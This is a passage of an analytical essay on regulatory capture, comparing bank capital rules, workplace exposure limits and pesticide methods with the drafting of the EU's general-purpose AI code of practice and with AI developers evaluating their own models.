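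Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, used archives and interviews with participants to study the making of Basel II. Young agrees that private lobbyists had unprecedented access to the Basel Committee, but finds that access did not always give them influence, and that their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. An earlier thesis, Young (2010), *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation*, compared lobbying campaigns at the international level and in five countries. Conflict between businesses strongly affected whether a campaign succeeded. No single condition was enough to produce influence, and the only combination that was enough was fragile.

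Lall and Young disagree partly because they chose cases differently. Lall wanted to explain why Basel II missed its goals, so he started with the provisions responsible and worked backwards. This is a good way to learn how lobbying succeeds but a poor way to learn how often, because the sample is less likely to include provisions on which the banks lost. Young set out to compare successful and unsuccessful campaigns, which is a better way to measure how reliably lobbying works. But even a low success rate would be worrying if the successes included the provisions that mattered most.

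Whether Basel III counts as a failure also depends on the baseline. Lall counts it as one because the final text was looser than the committee's own proposals, but it was stricter than the previous standard and more than doubled the core capital minimum. Commain compared proposals and final rules on 29 issues in Basel III, and set out to explain why the banks won important concessions but failed to stop several demanding new requirements that they had strongly opposed. Successful lobbying depended on strong collective action by the financial industry and on circumstances that the industry did not control.

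*The political economy of financial regulation* studies individual regulators' positions on Basel II and III using leaked voting records, checked against public speeches. A regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a proposal if its country's "national champion" bank opposed it. This makes coincidence a less likely explanation for the banks' successes. Still, a regulator and a bank may oppose a rule for the same legitimate reason, such as its poor fit with their country's financial system.

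On this evidence, large banks influenced some important provisions of both accords, and Lall's account of early access plausibly explains how. The claim that they captured the whole process is weaker because they lost some campaigns. The dispute is a reason to examine AI guidance one requirement at a time, including requirements that companies tried and failed to weaken.

### Evidence from AI policy

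The theory of information capture predicts that AI companies will overwhelm American regulators with technical information, and the companies' written comments are an obvious place to look for evidence of this. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, from ten agencies. They included only proposals and requests that the agency later followed with a response, such as a guidance document or a report. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, checked the results against comments they had annotated by hand, and compared different kinds of commenters while controlling for length.

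In public comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than any other group except individuals. Government bodies, civil society groups, trade associations and universities cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Trade associations cited far more laws and government documents than individual companies did, so companies may be leaving that part of the argument to the associations that represent them. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

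This is a useful correction, but citations are an imperfect measure of information. A company that describes an unpublished test of its own model may tell an agency something nobody else could, without citing anything. The researchers also excluded attachments shorter than two pages, which removed more than 10,000 submissions, mostly from individuals. They did not measure how agencies used the information commenters supplied, so their results cannot show whether any guidance changed.

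Companies can influence policy through many channels besides formal comments. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, academia and civil society, most of them in the United States. They showed each expert a list of possible ways companies influence policy, asked whether any were missing, and asked which were most relevant to AI. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

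The mechanisms that came up most often, by Wei and colleagues' count, were:

- agenda-setting (15 of 17 interviews), in which companies influence which problems and solutions policymakers consider;
- advocacy (13), meaning direct participation such as lobbying, private meetings and hearings;
- academic capture (10), in which companies influence researchers, who then influence policymakers;
- information management (9), in which companies share information selectively, withhold it or mislead officials.

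Agenda-setting would be especially hard to detect by comparing drafts. If drafters accept from the start that a code should regulate the businesses that use AI models and not the developers, no later edit will show that anyone persuaded them. Procedural obstruction, such as deliberately stalling a standards committee, should leave clearer evidence, but only one interviewee mentioned it.

The interviews are evidence of what informed outsiders believed in early 2024. The researchers contacted nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and they recruited partly through convenience and referrals. Showing people a list may also have prompted some of their answers. Above all, the counts measure how many interviewees considered a mechanism important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. Most of the interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose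 AI was already captured. They also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so it would be hard to agree on the public interest against which to judge capture.

When describing what capture might look like, most interviewees worried about weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. One former congressional staff member thought large companies might want the law to codify what they already do, so that their competitors have to catch up while they avoid new costs. Such a rule could look strict to a newcomer even though it required nothing new of the companies that proposed it.

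Wei and colleagues also cite data showing that industry organisations had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI issues in Washington in 2023. In Europe, one interviewee said, 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry. These shares are similar to industry's 81% of comments on the air pollution rules, but they exclude access within the drafting process itself, such as the dedicated workshops for model providers on the EU code.

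Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 patterns of "corporate capture" from academic literature and media reports. They then looked for these patterns in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the global AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common kinds were "narrative capture", such as the argument that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

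The prominence of narrative capture fits with what Wei's interviewees said about agenda-setting, even though the two studies used different methods. But not all of the 249 cases are proven instances of capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. For example, a company that says regulation stifles innovation may fail to persuade people, or may even be right, and a company can harm the public by breaking privacy law without changing any rule.

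The frequencies that Birhane and colleagues report may also be quite different from those in the routine revision of technical guidance, because they chose articles about major political events, when companies make public arguments and journalists pay attention. Dozens of articles can cover a summit speech against red tape, while a change to one condition in a testing requirement may get no coverage. Their taxonomy is still useful as a list of things to look for.

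## What changed between the drafts of the EU's general-purpose AI code

Small edits to AI guidance are usually hard to trace, but they are easier to trace in the EU code because its drafters published three drafts before the final text of 10 July 2025. The drafts came out on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and the drafters explained many of their changes in the second and third.

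The table tracks five provisions across the four texts. Copyright has two rows because the rules on web crawling and on data from other suppliers eventually moved in opposite directions. Each label compares a text with the one before it.

| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risks | A taxonomy of risk types, natures and sources | Largely held: five mandatory risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination | Loosened: four mandatory risks; discrimination becomes optional | Partly tightened: the same four, plus a compulsory search for others |
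| External evaluation | A duty with little detail on who qualifies as an assessor | Mixed: clearer qualifications and clearer exemptions | Mixed: covers all identified risks, but with new exemptions and a delay | Mixed: no delay, but a narrower task for evaluators |
| Key performance indicators | The AI Office invites suggestions | Tightened: provisional indicators | Loosened: no indicators | Held: no indicators |
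| Whistleblower protection | General protection | Tightened: a list of the main duties in EU law | Mixed: no retaliation at companies of any size, but fewer listed duties | Loosened: no separate commitment |
| Copyright: web crawling | Respect for robots.txt; "best efforts" on other opt-outs | Largely held: "best" or "reasonable" efforts on several points | Largely held: similar wording | Tightened: firm duties |
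| Copyright: data from suppliers | Checks on "upstream" compliance | Largely held: assurances from suppliers and samples of data | Loosened: a question about suppliers' crawlers | Loosened: no measure |

Most of the clear loosening happened between the second and third drafts. The final text reversed some of it.

### The list of systemic risks

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Much of the argument over the list came from the tension between these conditions, because the second clearly covers fundamental rights but many threats to those rights don't require an advanced model.

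The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) named five risks that every signatory would have to treat as systemic:

- cyber offence;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks;
- large-scale harmful manipulation;
- large-scale illegal discrimination;
- loss of human oversight.

Signatories only had to consider other risks, such as privacy infringements and the spread of child sexual abuse material.

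The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) moved discrimination from the mandatory list of risks to a list of other risks "for potential consideration", where it appeared as "risk to non-discrimination". The drafters explained that some of the risks they had previously considered for the mandatory list were serious, but that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws, such as the data protection regulation, dealt with them better. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that Recital 110 of the Act explicitly mentions harmful bias and discrimination.

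The drafters had a reasonable argument, since the Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems that apply to the businesses that build and use them. However, the second draft had warned that one model could pass discriminatory patterns to many systems built on it, and the model's developer may be the only company able to correct the problem at its source. Those separate rules have also proved less dependable than they looked in March 2025, because the 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties.

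The final text, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, keeps the same four mandatory risks but has no optional list. Signatories must compile a list of risks that could stem from their model, covering five areas that include fundamental rights, and determine which are systemic. This is firmer than "potential consideration", but two tiers remain in practice. A company must always assess cyber offence, but it has to assess discrimination further only if its own analysis finds that risk systemic. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the result as a compromise and notes that the four mandatory risks hardly mention fundamental rights, except under manipulation.

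### External evaluation

Some participants wanted the first draft's provisions on external assessment to be stricter, while others wanted such assessment to be entirely voluntary. Model providers argued that there were too few capable assessors and feared that the measure would become a requirement to get approval before releasing a model.

The second draft required outside assessment before release only if the company could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market, or if it lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself. If it made a good-faith effort and found no qualified assessor, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why.

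The third draft was stricter in some ways. It now required external assessment of every systemic risk the company had identified, unless the model was similarly safe to an existing one or "safely derived" from one. A company that found no assessor had to treat the missing assessment as added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable. But the drafters also delayed the requirement until November 2025 to give companies time to find assessors, and let companies reject any assessor who would not agree to protect confidential information, even if that left no assessor.

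The final text omits the delay and extends the suggested length of a public call for evaluators from two weeks to 20 business days. But it narrows the evaluators' job to testing the model, which under the third draft would have been one part of a broader assessment of systemic risk. It also makes it easier for a company to claim that a new model is as safe as an old one. The third draft required the new model's scores on relevant tests to be no higher than the old model's, but the final text allows a company to disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.

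After releasing a model, signatories must give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. This is more specific than the second draft's "non-restrictive access", but companies will have a lot of influence over what counts as adequate.

External evaluation is not voluntary under the code, although some wanted it to be. Its scope still depends on the list of risks. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups pointed out that under the third draft, outside assessors would examine only the risks that providers had identified themselves. Once providers no longer had to assess discrimination, outside assessors might not examine it either.

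### Key performance indicators

A key performance indicator (KPI) is a measurable sign of whether a company is keeping a commitment. The AI Office used its feedback form on the first draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), to invite suggestions for a KPI on each measure. The second draft contained dozens of provisional KPIs. For example, companies would give outside assessors access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request, and would check every six months whether their safety framework was adequate.

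The drafters removed all of the KPIs from the third draft and told participants not to expect any in the final version. They said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead, and they moved parts of some copyright indicators into the main text. One reason they gave was that some participants had read the KPIs as compulsory, which the drafters had not intended.

Some of the dropped indicators had little value. One was the percentage of the code's commitments for which a company had written down a procedure, which would have measured its paperwork more than its safety. Others set standards that the final text relaxed. Companies now have to assess their frameworks at least every 12 months instead of every six.

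Later versions removed other fixed points of comparison. Under the second draft, companies were to define their risk levels on a scale comparable across signatories where possible. The drafters dropped this from the third draft because it contradicted the flexibility they had given companies to define the levels in different ways. On cybersecurity, the third draft required at least SL3, a level on a security scale published by the research organisation RAND. The final safety chapter lets each company set its own security goal, although the goal must cover insiders and non-state outside attackers, and the chapter lists many protections. The law firm Paul, Weiss concluded in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the final code had less detail on safety frameworks and relied more on general principles.

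These changes loosen what companies have to prove, even where the duty is the same. It is easy to tell whether a company missed a 30-day deadline, but the AI Office would have to argue about whether access was "adequate".

### Whistleblower protection

EU law already protects many whistleblowers. A 2019 directive requires companies to set up confidential reporting channels, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. It also forbids retaliation. At participants' request, the second draft listed these duties for signatories with more than 50 employees. The drafters encouraged smaller companies to adopt a simpler version.

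Other participants then objected that a summary of the directive could create legal confusion if its wording differed from the original. In the third draft, the drafters moved the summary to an explanatory note and added a short commitment that signatories of any size would not retaliate against workers who gave the AI Office or national authorities information about systemic risks. The change dropped some useful details, such as an indicator on anonymous reporting inside the company. But the new commitment covered employees of small companies, and apparently also warnings about dangers that broke no law.

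The final text has no separate commitment on whistleblower protection. It covers whistleblowing under a measure on promoting a healthy "risk culture" and confirms that the EU whistleblower directive still applies. A poor risk culture is much harder to prove than the dismissal of someone for contacting a regulator, so the change probably weakens the code even though the law stayed the same. In a statement accompanying the safety chapter, its drafters acknowledged remaining gaps in whistleblower protection and recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated channel for anonymous reports.

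### Copyright

The copyright provisions moved toward industry preferences in some respects and away from them in others. The AI Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets rightsholders opt out of having their work mined for data. All four texts require companies to respect robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what automated crawlers may not visit.

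*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation into the code by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued that prohibitions in the second draft had become suggestions in the third, with wording such as "best efforts" and "reasonable efforts". This is partly right, since the second draft required signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy and the third only encouraged it. But the second draft already repeatedly used "best efforts" and "reasonable and proportionate efforts", and "best efforts" was in the title of a measure in the first. The third draft also kept a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model, with an exception for open-source models, although the campaigners reported that the ban had turned into reasonable efforts to reduce infringing output. The "reasonable efforts" wording replaced a different commitment, to make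 "best efforts" to stop models reproducing the works they had trained on.

The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025), replaced most of this language with firm duties. Signatories commit to identifying and complying with other widely adopted machine-readable opt-outs, where they previously had to make best efforts. They must put technical safeguards in place to prevent infringing output, and deal with rightsholders' complaints within a reasonable time. They must also exclude piracy websites from their crawling. That duty is stronger than before but covers fewer sites, because the second draft covered "widely known" piracy sites and the final text covers only those that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent infringers.

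The rules on data obtained from third parties, by contrast, became weaker after the second draft. That draft required companies to make reasonable efforts to obtain copyright assurances from suppliers and judge whether they were plausible. If the assurances were insufficient, companies had to examine random samples of the data. The third draft only required reasonable efforts to find out whether a supplier's crawlers had obeyed robots.txt. None of the specific measures in the final copyright chapter requires a company to ask how a supplier collected a dataset, although signatories still need a general copyright policy and the chapter states that copyright law continues to apply to material that others have scraped.

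### Who had access to the drafters

Nearly 1,000 stakeholders were due to discuss the first draft, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024). They had two weeks to comment in writing on the first draft, almost four weeks on the second, including Christmas and New Year, and 19 days on the third. The first draft drew 354 written submissions and the second 336.

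The AI Office allowed participants 2,000 characters for each answer about transparency and copyright measures but only 500 for each answer about the list of systemic risks or risk assessment, though they could attach supporting documents. The office promised to keep responses confidential. This may have encouraged frank comments, but it prevents outsiders from checking which requests the drafters accepted.

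Companies that develop general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the drafters. One took place before the first draft existed, according to The Internet of Things' copy of the Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. Lall considered this kind of early access decisive in the making of bank capital rules. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that 15 US companies made up nearly half of the organisations on the invitation list. According to their sources, other participants never received minutes of these workshops, despite a commitment to share them.

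Everyone else took part mainly through large online meetings. The campaigners' sources said participants could not unmute themselves, and had to submit questions in advance and vote on which ones the drafters should answer. Civil society groups got a dedicated workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation that took part, said they were told by then that "there would only be minor changes possible".

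Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. They did in the process as a whole, but this mattered less because most participants could not speak. Meeting developers separately also made sense, since they knew which tests were feasible and would have to carry them out. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the AI Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society.

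Both campaign groups oppose corporate lobbying and relied partly on anonymous interviews, so their account of the meetings warrants some caution. The third draft supports part of their account, because its description of the drafting process mentions workshops for providers but none for civil society.

The campaigners also alleged a possible conflict of interest among the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. The contract went to the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and to the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank. Wavestone had a contract with Microsoft to help French companies adopt the Copilot assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of several large AI developers. CEPS had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members.

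According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Someone who summarises hundreds of comments can affect which ones get attention, but the campaigners found no example of a biased summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but may be problematic from a democratic point of view. He thought it important to know whether the consultants had declared the ties and how the Commission had assessed them. Wavestone would not discuss its tasks, and neither the Commission nor the other two contractors had replied by the time of publication.

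### What the companies asked for

The companies mainly argued that the drafts went further than the law. In confidential papers to EU member states, which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained, Google and Microsoft wrote that the requirements "go beyond the scope of the AI Act" and would harm innovation. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in its paper. On copyright, Google and Microsoft objected that they would have to prove their own compliance, which would "reverse the burden of proof".

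The argument about scope is a serious one, because a code of practice is supposed to help companies meet their legal duties, and unelected experts should not use it to add new ones. The drafters evidently agreed in some cases. In the third draft they deleted a measure on recording how many people used a model, because the Act did not require it. They also limited a requirement to publish safety frameworks and reports on individual models to cases where publication was necessary to assess or reduce risk. They said this was closer to the Act. But as they noted, publishing such documents was already common in the industry, so the code required less than many companies were already doing.

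The copyright objection is less convincing. The second draft would have required companies to make reasonable efforts to check their data and record what they did, but it did not change who has to prove infringement in court. Rightsholders also often cannot tell whether a developer used their work, so they would find infringement hard to prove without some disclosure from the company.

Participants who wanted stricter terms also won some changes. The second draft required companies to keep records of serious incidents for 12 months. Several participants thought this too short, and the drafters raised it to 36 months in the third draft. They also introduced fixed deadlines for reporting incidents; the second draft had only required companies to report them without undue delay.

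### Testing two changes for capture

The campaigners' strongest evidence concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft both argued, in identical wording, that large-scale illegal discrimination should move to the optional risks, and the next draft moved it there. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that the two companies had coordinated, though both may have copied the text from a trade association.

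Carpenter and Moss's test for capture begins with the public interest. The Act provides a standard for this, but the standard is unclear in this case. Recital 110 supports including discrimination as a systemic risk, but a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced models, and much simpler systems can also discriminate. Someone with no stake could therefore think that the third draft was closer to the law than the second.

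The code clearly shifted toward the companies' position between those two drafts, although the final text partly reversed the shift. The companies' intent is also clear, which is rare in research on capture. The change looks like successful lobbying, but that has not been proven. Google and Microsoft sent these papers to member states, and nobody has shown that the drafters saw them or heard the same request in a workshop. The drafters also gave a different, plausible reason for the change. The workshop minutes and the responses to the survey on the second draft could show who else asked for the change and whether the drafters had already decided on it.

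The removal of checks on suppliers' data is in some respects a better candidate for drift toward industry preferences. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with copyright law and makes no exception for data that a company obtains from others, so the final code leaves an obvious gap by having no specific measure on such data. The third draft weakened the checks, and the final text dropped them. Google and Microsoft had objected to them, and BusinessEurope, a business lobby group, had called copyright the "make or break" chapter of the code.

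But the same chapter became stricter on crawling, piracy sites and infringing output, which companies would presumably have prevented if they had controlled the drafting. In the meantime, the US government had also pressured the Commission with a letter calling the code excessively burdensome, so the stricter wording went against its wishes as well as the companies'. Companies may have accepted firm duties on their own crawling in return for none on their suppliers' data. Or the drafters may have decided they could not write a workable check on datasets that others had compiled. Peukert and Castets-Renard do not explain the deletion in the final chapter, which came without the notes on changes that had accompanied the earlier drafts.

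## What happens when regulated firms supply the measurements

A requirement can loosen while its wording stays the same, and comparing drafts will not reveal the change. Many safety rules require a company to act once a measured risk reaches a certain level. If the company does the measuring, its obligations shrink whenever its measurements come out lower. The best evidence of this comes from banking, because central banks keep records of what each bank predicted about a borrower and what the borrower then did.

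### How Basel II let banks estimate their own risk

The first Basel accord, in 1988, sorted bank assets into a few broad groups. A bank needed as much capital for a loan to a safe company as for a loan to a risky one, and it could charge the risky one more interest. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, tried to fix this by letting banks choose between two approaches. Under the standard approach, the risk weight of an unsecured loan to a company without a credit rating stayed at 100%. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank used its own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default (PD) within the next year, and a formula turned the estimate into a capital requirement.

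Letting banks use their own models to calculate capital requirements was sensible, because banks know their borrowers much better than supervisors do. Supervisors also had to approve the models first. But a bank that produced lower risk estimates now needed less capital.

For a loan to a company, the formula was roughly:

capital per euro lent = 1.06 × L × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)) − PD] × m

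L is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults. N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. R is the assumed correlation between borrowers' fortunes, and m adjusts for the length of the loan. Both R and m depend on the PD. The part in square brackets estimates how far defaults would exceed their usual level in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse.

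Suppose a bank has lent €100 million to companies whose true PD is 0.38%, but its models estimate 0.28%. The table assumes that L is 45% and loans last two and a half years, the standard values for the simpler version of the approach.

| Step | PD of 0.38% | PD of 0.28% |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers defaulting in the very bad year | 8.33% | 6.89% |
| After subtracting the PD | 7.95% | 6.61% |
| Multiplied by the 45% loss | 3.58% | 2.98% |
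| Adjusted for the length of the loans | 4.89% | 4.20% |
| Capital required, after the 1.06 multiplier | €5.19 million | €4.45 million |

The lower estimate saves the bank about €740,000 of capital, or 14%, under exactly the same rule.

A supervisor would find the error hard to spot. With 1,000 such borrowers, the bank would average 3.8 defaults a year at the true PD and 2.8 at its own estimate. Even if defaults were independent, the yearly number would vary by about two in either direction, so several years of results could fit either figure.

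### What German banks reported

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examined whether German banks estimated risk differently when their capital requirements depended on those estimates. It used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted internal models, but these were the largest banks and made about half of the loans.

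The way Germany introduced the system allowed a useful comparison, because supervisors approved models one portfolio at a time. For several years, the same bank reported estimates that determined capital for some loans and had no effect on capital for others. Some companies also borrowed from two of these banks, one whose estimate for the company determined capital and one whose estimate did not. Both banks were estimating the same default risk, because a company that defaults on one loan generally counts as defaulting on all of them.

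For the same company in the same year, estimates of the probability of default were 22% to 29% lower when they determined capital requirements. At the median probability of 0.38%, a gap of that size lowers the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The averages for all the loans these 45 banks made to companies show the same pattern:

| 2008 to 2012 | Estimates determined capital | Estimates had no effect on capital |
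|---|---|---|
| Average estimated PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks reported the loans under internal models as safer than the others, but those loans defaulted more often. The banks also charged more interest on them, which suggests that their loan officers knew roughly how risky the loans were. Behn and colleagues roughly calculate that using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

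The financial crisis alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups of estimates. Many forecasts made before 2008 were too optimistic, but the same banks' other estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too pessimistic afterwards, and the gap lasted through the recovery. It also seems unlikely that the gap arose because banks moved their most optimistic models to the new system first. Supervisors gave priority to models with good data and a good record, and the approved models were better at telling which companies would default, although they underestimated the overall level of risk.

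The underestimates were also largest where banks gained most from them. They were larger at banks that were short of capital, and for low-risk companies, where the formula turns a small cut in the estimated probability of default (PD) into a large cut in required capital. They were also larger under the advanced version of the approach, in which banks estimate their losses in a default as well.

None of this required anyone to falsify a number, so an inspector looking for fraud could have found nothing wrong. When an existing loan moved to the new system, the bank did not significantly lower its estimate. But among loans under internal models, banks underestimated defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans issued in the 12 months after the reform than for those issued in the 12 months before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure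 tends to stop working once people have a reason to aim at it. A bank chooses among many defensible models, and it has little reason to keep looking for errors in one that gives a convenient answer.

Large banks had lobbied over the text of Basel II, but this loosening happened after the text was final. It also helped the 45 banks compete, increasing their lending by about 9% relative to smaller banks, most of which could not afford to build the models. Behn and colleagues did not weigh the benefits of that extra lending against the weaker protection from losses.

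### The output floor

In December 2017 the central bank governors and supervisors who oversee the Basel Committee agreed on a correction called the output floor. Banks may still use internal models, but their total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. In the example, the standard approach requires €8 million of capital, so the floor would be €5.8 million. Both of the bank's estimates lead to a capital requirement below that floor, so a bank with only these loans would gain nothing by using the lower estimate.

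The floor applies to a bank's total, not to each loan, so a bank well above it can still save capital by underestimating risk. Like the 1988 system, though to a lesser degree, the floor also makes a bank with very safe borrowers hold more capital than their risk justifies.

Nine years later, neither the European Union nor the United States has fully applied the 2017 agreement. The EU's 2024 law phases in the floor, which is 55% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% only in 2030.

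The EU also made an exception that partly defeats the floor's purpose. Until the end of 2032, banks can calculate the floor using a risk weight of 65% instead of the standard 100% for companies without a credit rating, if the bank's own model puts their PD at 0.5% or less. For the €100 million of loans, this lowers the full floor from €5.8 million to €3.77 million. The 2017 agreement also made the formula milder, so the two estimates now give about €4.35 million and €3.73 million. A bank with only these loans could therefore keep nearly all of the saving from its lower estimate, and that same estimate qualifies it for the exception.

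Since its reforms after the 2008 crisis, the United States has had a different kind of floor, which stops large banks from using internal models to go below the general capital requirements. But at the beginning of December 2026, its regulators had still not adopted the final part of the Basel agreement. They published a new proposal in March that set no deadline for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). The Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise it, according to EconoTimes (*Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). The Chinese financial news site 中财网 reported that the March version would cut banks' capital requirements by about 5%, whereas an earlier one might have raised them by 20% (*美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利*, 2026).

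### Workplace limits that followed industry practice

Banks' estimates fed into a formula that public officials had written. In occupational health, companies' data have helped to set the limit itself.

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) is a private body, despite its name. Every year it publishes a booklet of threshold limit values (TLVs), the concentrations of chemicals in workplace air that it believes nearly all workers can be exposed to day after day without harm. A committee of volunteers chooses substances to study, reviews the evidence and drafts a value with a written justification. ACGIH publishes the draft as a notice of intended change, takes comments, and can adopt the value in a later booklet. The limits are guidance, but governments have often copied them. In the early 1970s OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, made the 1968 list legally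 binding, and many of those limits are still in force.

In *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (1988), Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem found that unpublished communications from companies had been important in setting these limits for 104 substances. For 15 of the substances, the written justification cited nothing else. They asked for copies of the unpublished material and mostly failed to get them. They also found that employees of Dow and DuPont, whom ACGIH listed as consultants, had primary responsibility for developing limits on chemicals their own employers made.

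This showed that companies had an opportunity to influence the limits, but not that the limits were too high. Company doctors were sometimes the only people who had examined workers exposed to a new chemical, so a committee that refused their data might have been unable to set any limit.

S. A. Roach and Stephen Rappaport tested the limits in *But They Are Not Thresholds* (1990). From the studies of people that ACGIH had cited in its 1976 justifications, they took those that reported both people's exposure to a chemical and how many of them had suffered ill effects. This gave them 158 pairs of figures. If nearly everyone was safe below the limits, studies of exposures at or below them should have found almost no ill effects. Only 11 did, a minority, and in eight cases everyone exposed had been affected. They got a very similar result from the 1986 edition.

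The limits correlated only weakly with the rate of ill effects, but surprisingly strongly with the exposures in the cited studies. Roach and Rappaport concluded that limits based on industrial experience appeared to reflect what the committee thought industry could achieve at the time. For example, if factories using a solvent typically had 50 parts per million in the air, studies of their workers would report exposures of about 50, and a committee relying on those studies might settle on a limit near 50, which most factories would already meet.

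Part of that correlation could have an innocent explanation. Researchers can study only the exposures that exist, and a careful committee might set a limit just below the lowest exposure known to cause harm, which would also make limits and exposures rise and fall together. Some of the ill effects may also have been mild. But neither explanation accounts for how often the committee read the evidence differently from the scientists it cited.

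ACGIH responded in 1990 with *Threshold Limit Values: A More Balanced Appraisal*. It still maintains that TLVs are guidelines based only on health, that its committee does not consider whether a limit is affordable or technically feasible, and that a TLV is not a fine line between safe and dangerous air. But it now requires committee members to declare conflicts of interest, and it considers an unpublished study only if the owner lets ACGIH cite it and give copies to anyone who asks. The rule on unpublished studies addresses the trouble Castleman and Ziem had getting the evidence.

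Some of the limits have since become much stricter. ACGIH lowered its limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 0.5 in 1997 and to 0.02 in 2024. An association of solvent companies sued ACGIH in 2004, which suggests that they did not control its limits. The yearly revisions that once let limits follow industry practice have therefore also let ACGIH correct them. The binding American limits have changed far less, partly because a court in 1992 struck down an attempt to update hundreds of them together.

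### Who designed the EU's pesticide assessment methods

A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the EU has to pay for the safety studies. Regulators interpret the studies, using methods for deciding, for example, whether tumours in treated rats count as an effect of the chemical. A regulator who compares the tumour rate in treated rats with rates in untreated rats from earlier experiments may conclude that it was within the normal range. That conclusion can depend on which earlier experiments are used.

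In *Industry Writing Its Own Rules* (2018), the campaign group Pesticide Action Network (PAN) Europe reported that industry had developed or promoted 11 of the 12 such methods it examined. It also reported that scientists with links to industry had sat on the expert panels that recommended methods to regulators.

The percentage is less informative than it looks, because PAN Europe chose the 12 methods itself and "developed or promoted" ranges from writing a method to speaking in favour of it at a conference. Industry also employs many toxicologists, so we would expect them to have worked on good methods as well as bad ones. To show that the methods had loosened protection, someone would have to assess the same pesticides with and without them, much as Behn and colleagues compared two banks' estimates for the same borrower.

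EU institutions have concentrated on who sits on the panels and who can see the data. In 2017 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides, tightened its independence policy by making people who had worked for industry wait two years before joining its panels. A 2019 law, passed after more than a million people petitioned about the weedkiller glyphosate, has required companies since March 2021 to notify EFSA when they commission a safety study, so they can no longer quietly drop one with bad results. EFSA publishes the studies, and in exceptional cases the European Commission can ask it to commission its own. Companies still choose the laboratory and pay for nearly all the testing, and the law did not require anyone to re-examine the methods that PAN Europe had criticised.

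### Developers that test their own models

Frontier AI developers run most of the safety evaluations of their own models, and they often design those evaluations too. They have even more freedom than the German banks, since a bank's estimate had a fixed meaning that anyone could later check against actual defaults. No equally clear event shows whether a company was right to conclude that its model could not help someone build a weapon.

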